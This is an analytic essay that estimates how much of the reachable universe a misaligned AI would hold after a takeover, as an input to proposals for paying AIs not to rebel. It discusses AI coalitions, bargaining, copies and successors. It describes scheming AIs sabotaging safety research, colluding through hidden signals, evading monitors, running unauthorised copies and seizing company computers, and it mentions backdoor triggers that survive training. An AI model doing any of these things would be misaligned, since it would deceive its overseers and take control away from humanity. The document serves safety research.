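# How much of the reachable universe one misaligned AI could expect to hold after a takeover

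## The gamble, the payment and the share at stake

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. In an AI takeover, one or more such systems seize control of the future from humanity. Most work on preventing takeover tries either to give AI systems the right goals (alignment) or to monitor and restrict them so that wrong goals do little damage (control). A small group of researchers has proposed paying misaligned AIs instead. Humans would promise such an AI some resources to spend as it likes. In exchange, the AI would work honestly or reveal its real goals, and would not try to take over.

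Whether an AI would accept a payment instead of attempting a takeover depends on what it thinks it would be giving up. The attempt might fail, and even a successful AI might end up with much less than the whole reachable universe, which the simplest calculations take as the prize. An AI that expected a smaller share should be willing to accept a smaller payment, and anyone who has estimated the share can calculate how much smaller.

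### Why pay a misaligned AI at all

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the basic argument with the example of an AI that wants to produce paperclips. If this AI starts making paperclips openly, humans will shut it down or modify it. It can only get a large number of paperclips by rebelling, and it loses almost nothing if the rebellion fails, because it had almost nothing to begin with. A payment gives it something to lose. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the same point about powerless agents in general in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, arguing that an agent with no cooperative options is left only with the uncooperative one.

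Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives the clearest picture of what humans would get in return. It opens with a fictional case set in March 2028, in which an AI named CoCo-Q has automated software engineering at a leading laboratory. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but knows that it could not overpower the company, let alone humanity, so it does its job while quietly sabotaging safety research that is hard to check. Nine months later the laboratory deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over. The laboratory never learned that CoCo-Q was misaligned. If the laboratory had struck a deal with it, CoCo-Q might have demonstrated its own misalignment, stopped the sabotage, and pointed out security holes and the secret signals that AI systems use to collude. Its reward would go to a foundation charged with furthering its interests, with most of the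 money held in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its word.

CoCo-Q is an early schemer, a misaligned AI that hides its goals but is too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Redwood Research sets the threshold at roughly a 1% chance of steering events to gain significant control of the future. Such an AI also expects stronger successors to replace it soon. Its alternatives to a deal are poor, so deals look more promising with early schemers than with an AI that is almost sure to take over.

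Present AI systems may well not want anything a payment could buy. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that this need not matter as long as an AI behaves as though it can make deals. There is little evidence on whether AIs behave this way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to put its objections to Fish directly. An experiment on that scale is weak evidence of how an AI would weigh a payment against control of the world. The analysis below assumes an AI that has stable goals and can compare the two.

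### The size of the prize

The yardstick for this comparison is the cosmic endowment, which is all the resources that an expansion launched from Earth now could ever reach if it were unopposed and no aliens were in the way. It is finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so even light leaving today can never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. He multiplies the volume inside it by an estimated density of galaxies, gets about 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounds this to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. Those galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is near the bottom of that range.

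Twenty billion galaxies is an upper bound that assumes travel at the speed of light. A spacecraft that averages a fraction of light speed covers only that fraction of the distance, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so a top speed of 10% of light speed would bring only a thousandth as much matter within reach. Ord also notes that dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up about 98% of all matter, and nobody knows whether either is useful. His limits assume the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy stays constant, and he warns that this is not settled science.

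Most of this uncertainty doesn't affect the AI's decision. If the payment is a fraction of the endowment, and human and AI spacecraft face the same physical limits, then a smaller reachable universe reduces the payment and what the AI could win by the same proportion. The absolute size matters only if the offer is in some other currency, such as dollars or computers. Even an entire galaxy is only about one part in 20 billion of the endowment, so any earthly sum would matter very little to an AI that wants as much as it can get.

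### The rule for a linear AI

Four quantities determine the choice. The success probability, p, is the AI's probability that a takeover attempt succeeds and leaves it among the winners. The captured share, s, is the fraction of the cosmic endowment that the AI expects to serve its own goals if that happens. The offer, x, is the fraction of the endowment that humans promise the AI in return for cooperation. Trust, q, is the AI's probability that humans keep that promise.

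Take a linear AI, one for which twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much. Suppose that a failed attempt is worth nothing to it, and that an unpaid promise is worth nothing either. Then:

- attempting takeover is worth p × s + (1 − p) × 0 = ps
- cooperating is worth q × x + (1 − q) × 0 = qx

The AI attempts takeover when **ps > qx**. It therefore prefers the attempt to the offer when its success probability, p, is above the refusal threshold, qx/s. For the AI to cooperate instead, x must exceed ps/q.

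The AI values resources linearly, so it cares only about its average share. It values a guaranteed 20% of the endowment the same as an even chance of 10% or 30%. An AI with diminishing returns, which values each additional unit of resources less than the last, would also care about the spread and would often accept a far smaller payment.

Assigning zero value to both a failed takeover and an unpaid promise is a simplification. Some of what the AI values might come about anyway, for instance because humans want a few paperclips too. If the AI can count on this background amount, b, whenever it neither wins nor receives the payment, and if s and x are totals that include b, the condition becomes p(s − b) > q(x − b). A small b changes little. The zero for an unpaid promise is harder to justify, because an AI that cooperates, is never paid and is still running may get another opportunity to rebel,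 while an AI that tried and failed has probably lost its last one. Where that is so, an unpaid promise is worth more than a failed attempt, and the simple rule overstates the payment needed for the AI to cooperate.

### Half the universe, or a tenth

The paperclip example in *Risk-Averse AIs* applies this rule to an AI that wants to maximise the expected number of paperclips. The AI turns resources into paperclips at a constant rate, so it values resources linearly. It gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe, so humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling.

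The paper regards an offer that large as close to unusable. More than half of everything would go to paperclips, and an AI with that much wealth might soon be able to seize the rest. The AI also might not believe that humans would hand over so much, in which case rebellion would remain its best bet. The paper's remedy is to train AI systems to have diminishing returns. But the figure of one half also depends on s, the share of the endowment that the AI expects to keep after winning. With p = 0.5, the required offer is 0.5 × s/q, where q is the probability the AI assigns to being paid. The example arrives at one half by tacitly setting both s and q to 1.

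If the AI instead expects to hold a fifth of the endowment after a successful takeover, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the endowment, and any larger offer beats it. In Ord's round numbers, the offer now has to exceed two billion galaxies rather than ten billion, although the AI's chance of winning is still 0.5.

Doubt about payment has the opposite effect. *Risk-Averse AIs* elsewhere describes an AI that assigns only a 51% probability to humans keeping their promise. The table applies that figure to the linear AI, with the success probability still at 50%.

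| Captured share (s) | Trust (q) | Offer must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% of the endowment |
| 1 | 0.51 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | about 20% |

The second row is close to the limit, because humans cannot offer more than the whole endowment. When s = 1, a deal is therefore possible only if the AI thinks payment more likely than its own victory. When s = 0.2, its trust in payment need only exceed 10%, a fifth of its probability of success. A smaller s may also make the offer more credible. Redwood Research observes that humans can make up for weak credibility by offering more, but that implausibly high offers might themselves reduce credibility. A promise of a tenth of the universe is still strange, but it is easier to believe than a promise of 98%. If the AI does believe it more readily, q rises and the required offer falls further.

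A powerful linear AI would still require a large offer, because the required offer falls only in proportion to the share of the endowment the AI expects to hold after winning. At a 50% chance of success, a single galaxy would be enough only if the AI expected about one ten-billionth of the endowment. The paper's objections to offering half the universe also apply, with less force, to offering a tenth of it. For an early schemer, the low probability of success reduces the required offer more than the smaller share does. At p = 0.01, with full trust, the offer must exceed 1% of the endowment if s = 1, and 0.2%, or about 40 million galaxies, if s = 0.2.

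Humans might also want something smaller than a promise never to rebel. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a linear AI that can do a useful piece of safety work, which would lower its chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, and puts the necessary payment at almost 2% of the universe. The figure is almost 2% rather than 1% if the payment adds something only in the 51% of cases where the AI does not end up with the universe anyway, so that a payment of x has to satisfy 0.51x = 0.01. On the same assumption, an AI with a captured share of 0.2 would do the work for a little under 0.4%.

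### Losing outright and winning less

An AI can lose a takeover outright, or win but capture only part of what is at stake. It is easy to count the same loss in both p and s. The chance of losing outright lowers p, while the captured share s counts only what the AI holds after winning. The AI loses outright if humans defeat the attempt, or if humans lose but the AI's partners then destroy it and its goals get nothing. If the partners instead leave it a third of the galaxies, the AI has still won, and the loss of the other two thirds lowers s.

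Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that a coalition including itself overthrows human control, and a one-in-three chance that the coalition then eliminates it. Its probability of success, p, is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. If it expects to hold half the endowment if it survives, its share, s, is 0.5 and the attempt is worth 0.2. Someone who also included the risk of elimination in s would count it twice, getting s = 1/3 and a value of 0.13. They would conclude that an offer of 15% was enough, but the AI would turn it down.

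For an AI that values resources linearly, a given loss can be counted in either its chance of victory or its share s, as long as it isn't counted in both, because the product is the same. The choice matters for an AI with diminishing returns, which would prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything. The same action can also raise one factor and lower the other. Recruiting allies, for example, may raise an AI's chance of victory but reduce its share, so a small s doesn't prove that the attempt is unattractive.

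All of these numbers are the AI's own estimates. An AI that wrongly expects to keep everything will demand the full payment, whatever would really happen after its victory. Winning also doesn't have to mean ruling alone. Redwood Research notes that its argument about powerful AI systems still holds if the AI gets only a substantial proportion of total power, and it uses "take over" for that case as well. After a takeover in this broader sense, the AI's share could easily be below 1. It could lose some of the total to other AI systems that win with it, copies and successors with different goals, surviving humans, alien civilizations that already hold part of the territory, delay before the expansion begins, and war.

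## Division among AI systems that take over together

An AI that needs other AIs' help to take over has to share the resources with them, and whatever goes to AIs with different goals does not advance its own. The share it can expect therefore depends on how many AIs with separate goals are among the winners and how strong each of them is.

### One winner or several

*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) calls the two possibilities AI monotheism, in which one AI improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent than everything around it, and AI polytheism, in which many AIs compete.

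Whether one AI can win alone depends on its lead and on how fast AI is growing. Suppose the leading AI is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and both double their usable resources at the same steady rate. If a doubling takes a year, the leader has about 1.4 times as much as the rival and can't ignore it, but if a doubling takes a month, the leader has 64 times as much. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can automate all of AI research and development, partly because humans lose oversight at that stage. The first AI to get there could widen its lead over the others, but it would still have to stay ahead long enough to turn better software into control of factories and weapons.

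*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), describes two ways to end up with several contenders rather than one. Growth might be slow enough that no laboratory gets far ahead, or a laboratory with a clear lead might run several AIs at once, hoping that they would keep each other in check. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI systems may coordinate effectively, so that many turn on humans together.

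The number of contenders could still be small. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He concluded that the values of one to ten minds would direct almost everything. He counted all the copies of a model as one mind, which is right only if they share its goals. Kokotajlo also said that security experts at the major laboratories think the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them already and could take what it wanted. Such theft would shrink a company's lead, but it might not shrink the AI's lead, because a stolen copy that kept its original goals could be an ally.

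### Equal and unequal allies

Suppose that a takeover needs n equally strong AIs that want the same resources for different purposes. None of them can threaten the others with more than they can threaten in return, so the natural expectation is that each gets 1/n of the endowment. With Kokotajlo's upper figure of ten minds, that is 10% each. Adding the second AI makes by far the most difference, since it reduces the first one's share from 100% to 50%, while adding a tenth reduces the share of each of the other nine from about 11% to 10%.

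An AI with some chance of succeeding alone would therefore be reluctant to recruit allies. If that chance is 5%, a solo attempt is worth 5% of the endowment in expectation. With four equal allies, the AI would keep only a fifth, so the coalition's chance of success would have to exceed 25% for joining to be worthwhile. An early schemer has almost no chance alone, so it gives up very little by sharing.

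Allies are rarely equal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a now-standard way to predict how unequal parties divide something. Each party has a fallback, what it would get if negotiations broke down. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

Take two AIs that have just defeated humanity. If they fight each other, the war wastes half of the endowment. The weaker AI has a 20% chance of winning the war and the stronger one an 80% chance, so their fallbacks are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the weaker AI's share under an agreement is s, then:

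- the weaker AI gains s − 0.1
- the stronger AI gains (1 − s) − 0.4 = 0.6 − s

The product (s − 0.1)(0.6 − s) is largest at s = 0.35, halfway between 0.1 and 0.6, so the weaker AI gets 0.35 and the stronger one gets 0.65. Each gets its fallback plus 0.25, which is half of the 0.5 that a war would have wasted. If n AIs have linear values and want the same resources, each gets its fallback plus 1/n of what remains after subtracting all the fallbacks from the total.

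The weaker AI's share here is larger than its 20% chance of winning a war because war would waste so much of the endowment. If war wasted only a tenth of the endowment, the fallbacks would be 0.18 and 0.72, and the division would be 0.23 and 0.77. As the fraction wasted falls towards zero, each AI's share approaches its chance of winning the war. An AI that is much weaker than its partners can't expect a 1/n share unless its partners would lose a great deal by fighting.

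Nash derived his solution from four conditions. The parties waste nothing, parties in identical positions get identical amounts, and the outcome stays the same if value is measured in different units or if options that nobody would have chosen are removed. Real negotiators may not behave like this. If the stronger AI could bind itself in advance to accept nothing below 0.8, the weaker one would have to choose between 0.2 and its fallback of 0.1, and it would take the 0.2. So 0.35 is a reasonable central estimate of the weaker AI's share, but the ability to commit first could change it substantially.

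### When a takeover doesn't need every AI

Suppose there are five equal AIs and any three are enough to take over. Three form a coalition and win, and each gets 1/3, leaving the other two with nothing. Before the coalition forms, each AI has a 3/5 chance of being in it, so its expected share is 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5, the same as if all five had shared equally.

Both 1/3 and 1/5 are correct shares, but 1/3 is the one to multiply by p, because p already includes the chance of being left out. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that some group of three succeeds, then p = 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3, s = 1/3, and the attempt is worth 0.1 of the endowment. Multiplying p by 1/5 instead would give 0.06, which counts the risk of exclusion twice.

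Coalitions like this are also unstable. If three AIs have agreed to take a third each, the two outsiders can offer one of them 40% and keep 30% each for themselves. All three would be better off, and the two AIs they abandon could then make a similar offer. An agreement among all five is unstable too, since any three members could drop the other two and go from 20% each to 33%. An AI in this position has good reason to doubt any particular agreement unless something enforces it, even if it still expects a fifth on average.

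The division is much less equal when one leader can choose between interchangeable helpers. Suppose AI A can take over with the help of either B or C, but B and C can't take over without A. The Shapley value, which averages what each party adds to the group over every order in which the parties could join, gives A 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. Competition could reduce the helpers' shares further, because A needs only one of them and each would accept a little less to avoid being left out. An AI with almost enough of a lead to win alone could therefore expect most of the endowment, and its helpers could each expect far less than a third.

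### Allies that want different things

The shares in all of these divisions add up to one because the AIs want the same resources. Two AIs that value different resources can each get more than half of what they want. Suppose one AI gets 80% of its value from the energy of stars and 20% from the raw matter of planets and gas, while the other AI's proportions are reversed. An even split of both resources gives each AI 50% of the value it could have had alone, but each gets 80% if it takes all of the resource it values more. In the decision rule, s would then be 0.8 for both, since s measures how far the endowment serves the AI's own goals.

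Differences in timing work the same way. An AI that wants results soon could take the nearby galaxies, while a patient one waits for the distant ones. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as much diamond as possible could agree to make diamond paperclips.

It is hard to say how far such trades would go. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so two AIs with unrelated goals could easily want the same resources. *Scheming Is Less Rational than X-risk Tropes Suggest* takes the more hopeful view that the universe is large enough for many entities to get much of what they want. That is plausible for AIs with diminishing returns, which could be nearly satisfied with a small part of a huge universe. The universe's size doesn't help linear AIs competing for the same matter, because each AI's fraction stays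 the same however large the universe is.

Each AI's share also depends on the form of the agreement. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests that the winners would build a joint successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own, and give it all their resources. Such a successor would be good at finding trades like the one between energy and matter. But suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and both use the same metal. A successor that maximised a weighted sum of the two totals would use all the metal for whichever product added more to the sum per tonne, unless the two tied exactly. Linear AIs would probably want a firmer agreement, such as a fixed quota for each or a border between their territories.

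### Twenty AIs that value only their own power

Lukas Finnveden, who has written research notes on trading with misaligned AIs, argues that disagreement among AIs could make payment much more practical. He starts with a case where no trade is possible. If humans and AIs are two united sides that both value resources linearly, whatever one side gains the other loses (apart from risks that would destroy both).

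Finnveden is not optimistic that humans could buy off a united group of linear AIs, even if humans have diminishing returns and are willing to offer a lot. If humans sincerely offered half of all future resources, he puts the chance that they would follow through at perhaps 50%, and the AIs might halve that to 25% because they can't easily check the evidence. He estimates that the offer might prevent a takeover attempt that had a 10% chance of success. With q = 0.25, x = 0.5 and s = 1, the simple rule gives a similar refusal threshold of 12.5%.

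Finnveden uses an example with 20 AIs that value only their own power to show how much could change when AIs struggle to coordinate. If all 20 have equal prospects, each can expect a twentieth of the endowment from a successful takeover. If the attempt has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 2.5% of the endowment to each AI, and an AI that fully trusts humans should accept any offer above that. A single AI with the same chance of success would want more than 50%, because it would not have to share.

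Giving all 20 AIs 2.5% each would still take 50%, so dividing the AIs doesn't reduce the total needed to satisfy every one of them. Humans can give up less when they need to win over only a few. If any one of the 20 could expose the plot in time, offering 3% to whichever AI exposes it could be enough. If the takeover needs only 11 of the 20, humans have to win over ten, which takes at least 25%. How much less humans give up therefore depends on how many AIs the plot can lose and still succeed, as well as on how many share the prize.

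Finnveden's rough calculations elsewhere in the notes also show why having several AIs to approach can help. If three AIs each have an independent 20% chance of cooperating, the chance that at least one cooperates is about 49%. If better promises raise each AI's chance to 35%, the chance of at least one cooperating rises to about 73%. Independence is a strong assumption, because AIs with similar training may well make the same choice.

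The example also assumes that no AI cares about another's success. If the 20 AIs shared some of their goals, each would gain something from another's victory and so would expect more than a twentieth. Redwood Research expects many misaligned AIs either to have clearly self-regarding goals or to be very unsure what they would value on reflection. Those in the second group would also be unsure whether other AIs share their values. Finnveden guesses that a scheming AI that cares about resources on a large scale has a 75% chance of not sharing values with other AIs. Neither claim is based on measurements of actual scheming AIs.

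### Could rival AIs trust each other?

Finnveden's optimism depends on AIs finding it hard to trust one another. An AI that helps others take over has to trust them to reward it afterwards, just as it would have to trust humans. He thinks that humans and the AIs with a chance of taking over start from a similar position, since both have trouble making believable promises, and that humans could gain an advantage with a decent amount of effort.

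*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* takes the opposite view, reviewing well-known arguments that superintelligent AIs would find it easy to cooperate. Very good reasoners might converge on the same methods, so that each could predict what the others would do and cooperate without communicating. They might be able to read each other's code and check that a joint successor had the agreed values. They might hide messages from human supervisors in ordinary text. Humans could do none of this, and the AIs would have no reason to help them join, because each new member of the alliance would mean dividing the universe among more parties.

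The essay treats these arguments as plausible but unnecessary. Its main argument is that powerful parties communicate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones. Its example is a tribe that tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other by offering to help one of them. The tribe loses because it is absent from most of the negotiations. The two powers hate each other but meet constantly, and between the tribe's occasional visits they work out what it is doing and the other power makes a better counter-offer.

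The first respondent to the essay predicts rival coalitions instead. AIs that are partly aligned with humans would unite around their partial concern for humanity, and the fully misaligned AIs would form a counter-coalition out of necessity. The respondent compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and expects that the Axis powers would have fought each other if they had won. The colonial story also assumes that the AIs can talk freely, but developers could restrict and monitor their communication.

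The disagreement depends partly on how capable the AIs are. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* considers a roughly human-level AI that couldn't seize power even with the help of every other existing AI. It would have to rely on future AIs that it has never met, that have promised it nothing and may not care about keeping promises. Humans can at least talk to it openly and show it evidence. The proposal is less hopeful about two AIs well above human level that could take over together. They might communicate in secret, understand each other's decisions, or change their own code to make a commitment easy to check. It is unclear how far above human level they would have to be.

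AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, illustrates a successful alliance of this kind, though it is not evidence that AIs would form one. In one of its endings, misaligned American and Chinese AIs negotiate what their governments believe is a peace treaty. The AIs use it to create a joint successor that pursues a compromise between their goals, and humanity loses control. If the two AIs had equally good alternatives to a deal and wanted the same resources, each could expect about half of what they took.

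Easy cooperation would raise the AIs' chance of success and avoid any losses from fighting each other, but they would still have to share what they won. Even if the essay is right about how readily AIs would ally, an AI that needs four equal partners with other goals still expects about a fifth of what the group wins.

### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

AIs at different companies could also agree to share power before it is clear which of them will win. Whichever AI won would give the others a fixed part of the endowment. For five equal AIs with linear values, the agreement alone would bring no benefit, because a guaranteed fifth is worth the same as a one-in-five chance of everything. They would gain only if it stopped them from sabotaging each other, made the takeover more likely to succeed, or let them trade resources that they value differently.

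AIs with diminishing returns have a much stronger reason to agree to share. If an AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2 to it and a guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45. But the winner may refuse to share, since it no longer needs the others, and any AI that starts to pull ahead has a growing incentive to leave the agreement. A promised fifth is worth the full 0.45 only if the AIs can bind themselves to share before they know which of them will win.

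An AI that can't itself win faces a similar choice about which side to help. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives a formula for this choice. Suppose, for example, that humans have a 60% chance of keeping control if the AI works against them and a 61% chance if it helps them. Humans promise it x, and the other AIs promise it y. The AI trusts both promises and places no value on the other AIs' goals.

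- helping humans is worth 0.61x
- helping the other AIs is worth 0.4y

The AI should help humans if the share they offer, x, is more than about 0.66 times the share the other AIs promise, y. If the other AIs promise 5% of the endowment, humans have to offer more than about 3.3%. If the AI trusts the other AIs only half as much as it trusts humans, that threshold falls to about 1.6%. Here q includes the chance that humans stay in control long enough to hand over the share they promised.

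The two sides might then bid against each other for the AI's help. According to the proposal, the bids would have two limits. If the AI can raise humanity's chance of winning by only 1%, humans would never offer it more than 1% of the future. And even an AI that could decide the outcome couldn't demand everything, because humans and the other AIs could make a deal without it. The proposal doesn't specify where the bidding would settle between those limits.

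An offer from humans could increase the share that an AI expects from a takeover. Suppose two equal AIs are certain to succeed together and can do nothing separately, so they would normally split the endowment in half. Humans then credibly offer one of them 20%. If that offer serves as its fallback in Nash's solution, its share of the takeover rises to 60%, which is 20% plus half of the remaining 80%. In other bargaining models, an outside offer matters only when it is better than what the AI would have received anyway, so an offer of 20% would leave the even split unchanged. Which model is more accurate matters to humans negotiating with one member of a possible coalition, because under Nash's solution a low offer could fail to win the AI over and leave it with a better deal from its partner.

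## Copies and successors whose goals differ

An AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and a company can run many copies of it at once. Kokotajlo counts a million copies as one mind. For estimating how much of the reachable universe one AI would hold, this is correct only if each copy values the other copies' gains as much as its own. If each copy wants resources only for itself, the copies are rivals even though their weights are identical.

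The same problem arises between generations of models. An early scheming model may have to rely on a later model to carry out the takeover, and the later model may have different goals.

### How much one copy values another's gains

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy of the AI. This works whether a copy values $5 for another copy as much as $5 for itself, not at all, or somewhere in between.

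The cases in between need a number. Let w be the weight that a copy gives to another copy's resources compared with its own. It works like an exchange rate: if a copy would give up $1 only when another copy gained at least $100, then w = 0.01. Now suppose that N copies take over and split the endowment equally. Each copy receives 1/N. The other N − 1 copies also receive 1/N each, and it values each of those portions at w/N. Measured against having the whole endowment for itself, the copy's captured share is

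s = 1/N + w(N − 1)/N = (1 + w(N − 1))/N

For a million copies, using Ord's round figure of 20 billion galaxies, the formula gives:

| Weight on other copies (w) | Captured share (s) | Equivalent in galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 billion |
| 0.01 | just over 1% | about 200 million |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 20,000 |

In the middle row, almost all of the value comes from what the other copies receive. Running two million copies would halve the last row's value but barely change the middle row's, because the captured share is close to w once N is much larger than 1/w.

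A little doubt about w also makes a large difference. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that, on reflection, it would care about all its copies equally and a 90% chance that it would care only about itself. If it assigns the whole endowment the same value in both cases, its captured share is about 10%, which is a hundred thousand times the figure for zero caring. An AI should expect a share near one in a million only if it is almost certain that it doesn't care about its copies.

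Copies may also fall into groups. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, might split a million copies into four equal groups, where each copy cares equally about every copy in its own group and not at all about the others. Each copy's share would then be a quarter, regardless of how many copies were in its group. The formula still works if N is the number of groups, and the groups would have to bargain much as different AI systems would.

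The equal split is an assumption. A copy that holds a fraction *a* of the endowment values the outcome at a + w(1 − a), so a copy that expected more than an equal share would expect a higher value than the formula gives. But identical copies have no obvious reason to expect different shares, and the average value across all of them is the same as under an equal split.

### Why copies of one model might want different things

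Copies with identical weights can want different outcomes, because a goal can refer to whoever has it. Two copies that each want as much computing power as possible "for me" would compete for it, even though their goals are worded identically. There is no such conflict between two copies that want paperclips, because neither cares which one runs the factory.

Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives some less obvious examples. An AI might want its original data centre to stay undisturbed and record high rewards forever, or it might want control over all future copies of itself. How far such a goal divides the copies depends on what the AI counts as itself. The value of w is 0 if it counts only the running copy, and 1 if it counts the weights, because every copy then has the same interest.

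Some self-regarding goals are also easy to satisfy. Redwood Research mentions an AI that cares about its own well-being and needs few resources to secure it. An AI that wants one data centre to record high rewards would have little use for a billion galaxies, except perhaps to protect the data centre. The one-in-a-million share therefore applies to an unusual AI that wants unlimited resources, but only if this particular copy controls them.

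Copies can also behave as though they had different goals because they see different prompts. Redwood Research describes a model that schemes in some contexts and in others only exploits flaws in how its current task is scored. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Prompts designed to expose the behaviour also set it off, at rates of up to 15% during training. After further training penalised this, the models stopped responding to those prompts but behaved as badly as before when the real trigger appeared.

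A split between copies that scheme and copies that don't probably affects the chance of a successful takeover more than the share of the reachable universe captured afterwards. A scheming copy may get no help from the others. But if it wins anyway, it can choose which prompts they see, and so which kind of behaviour shapes the future.

An AI may have only a vague idea of what it wants, so copies that began with the same goals could reach different conclusions if they reflected separately, after different experiences. A reader of Redwood Research's proposal pointed out that an AI unsure of its values might still expect everyone to reach similar ones in the end, as some people expect of human moral thinking. Such agreement seems more plausible among copies of one model than among unrelated models, because the copies start out the same. An AI worried about divergence could also reflect once,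 before it spread, and give every copy its conclusions.

Goal changes from retraining are harder to avoid. Developers change a model's weights from one version to the next, and a version whose goals have changed no longer serves the previous one. After a takeover, the winning AIs would control their own training, but they would still want to learn and become more capable. Each upgrade could alter their goals, so they would face the same alignment problem their developers had.

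### Drift between distant colonies

Distance makes this problem worse. Messages between galaxies take millions or billions of years, and because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, colonies in different galaxy clusters will eventually lose contact for good. If a colony's goals drift after that, colonies in other clusters can't correct them.

Small errors could add up to a large loss. Suppose each new colony has a 0.1% chance of ending up with different goals from the colony that founded it. After a thousand foundings in a row, only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the lines of descent would still have the original goals. If every colony instead copied its goals directly from the first one, 99.9% would have the original goals, because each would be only one step removed.

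Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could avoid most of this loss. They think it would be feasible to preserve detailed goals exactly and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They start from the fact that computers can copy digital information perfectly and repair it when damaged. Suppose a colony keeps three copies of a file specifying its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks. If it always restores the version most copies share, the chance of losing the original falls to about 0.03%, or about 0.001% with five copies.

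An AI's goals may not be stored separately from everything else it has learned, so learning something new could change what it wants. To guard against this, the AI could also store a complete copy of its original self. A colony unsure whether a plan still fitted the original goals could run the copy and ask it. Colonies that could no longer talk to each other would still get the same answer if they asked the same question in the same way.

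Perfect storage works well against accidental drift, provided that the AI sets the system up before it expands and that nobody with access to the stored copies wants to change them. Drift should then take little away from the share the AI captures. But perfect storage would not end the rivalry between copies that each care only about themselves, because it would preserve the goals that cause it.

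### Evidence from current models

There is little direct evidence on how much copies of current models value each other's gains. The models are so sensitive to prompt wording that it is hard to say what even a single copy wants. When Finnveden prompted Claude 3 Opus to consider what it might do with a payment, it listed several possibilities, then added that it was not convinced they were real preferences. They might have been extrapolations from its training to help people. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) therefore recommends checking whether a model's choices and apparent goals stay the same under very different prompts, including some that imply the questioner wants it to accept an offer and some that imply the opposite.

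Agents with different final goals can have the same reason to join an operation, so seeing copies act together would not settle whether they share final goals.

Copies are also unusually able to coordinate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* points out that an agent can predict an identical copy of itself better than a stranger, so even copies that care only about themselves could coordinate whenever all of them would gain. Redwood Research adds that an AI that can collude with its own copies may not be able to coordinate with future AIs. Copies only have to settle on the same arbitrary signal, while coordinating with an AI that doesn't exist yet takes several other difficult skills.

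Good coordination among copies is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of p, but it is weak evidence about s. A more direct test would give a copy real choices between a reward for itself and a larger reward for another copy, and find the exchange rate at which it switched. The tester would have to repeat this under many prompts, since the rate might vary from one to the next.

### Three ways to gain from a successor

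According to Redwood Research, an early schemer such as CoCo-Q can keep much influence over the future after stronger models replace it only if a successor takes over or prepares the way for a still later model to do so. The model that takes over must also be willing to advance the early schemer's goals.

The early schemer could help with the takeover by running unauthorised copies of itself, influencing employees, working with spies or, most ambitiously, trying to seize control of the company's computers. Less risky options include writing insecure software, doing poor safety research, or ignoring a successor's misbehaviour when the company asks it to act as a monitor. Helping is worthwhile for the schemer only if the winner gives it something in return, and Redwood Research considers three ways that could happen.

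In the simplest case, convergence, the successor happens to have goals similar to the early AI's. This is almost impossible if the early AI's goals are about itself, and unlikely if training picks goals more or less at random from the many that would produce good performance. But failed training might not be random. The same methods could keep producing the same simple substitutes for what the developers wanted, and these could look arbitrary to humans while varying little between models. Finnveden guesses that there is a 75% chance that a scheming AI doesn't share values with other AIs, which leaves a 25% chance that it does.

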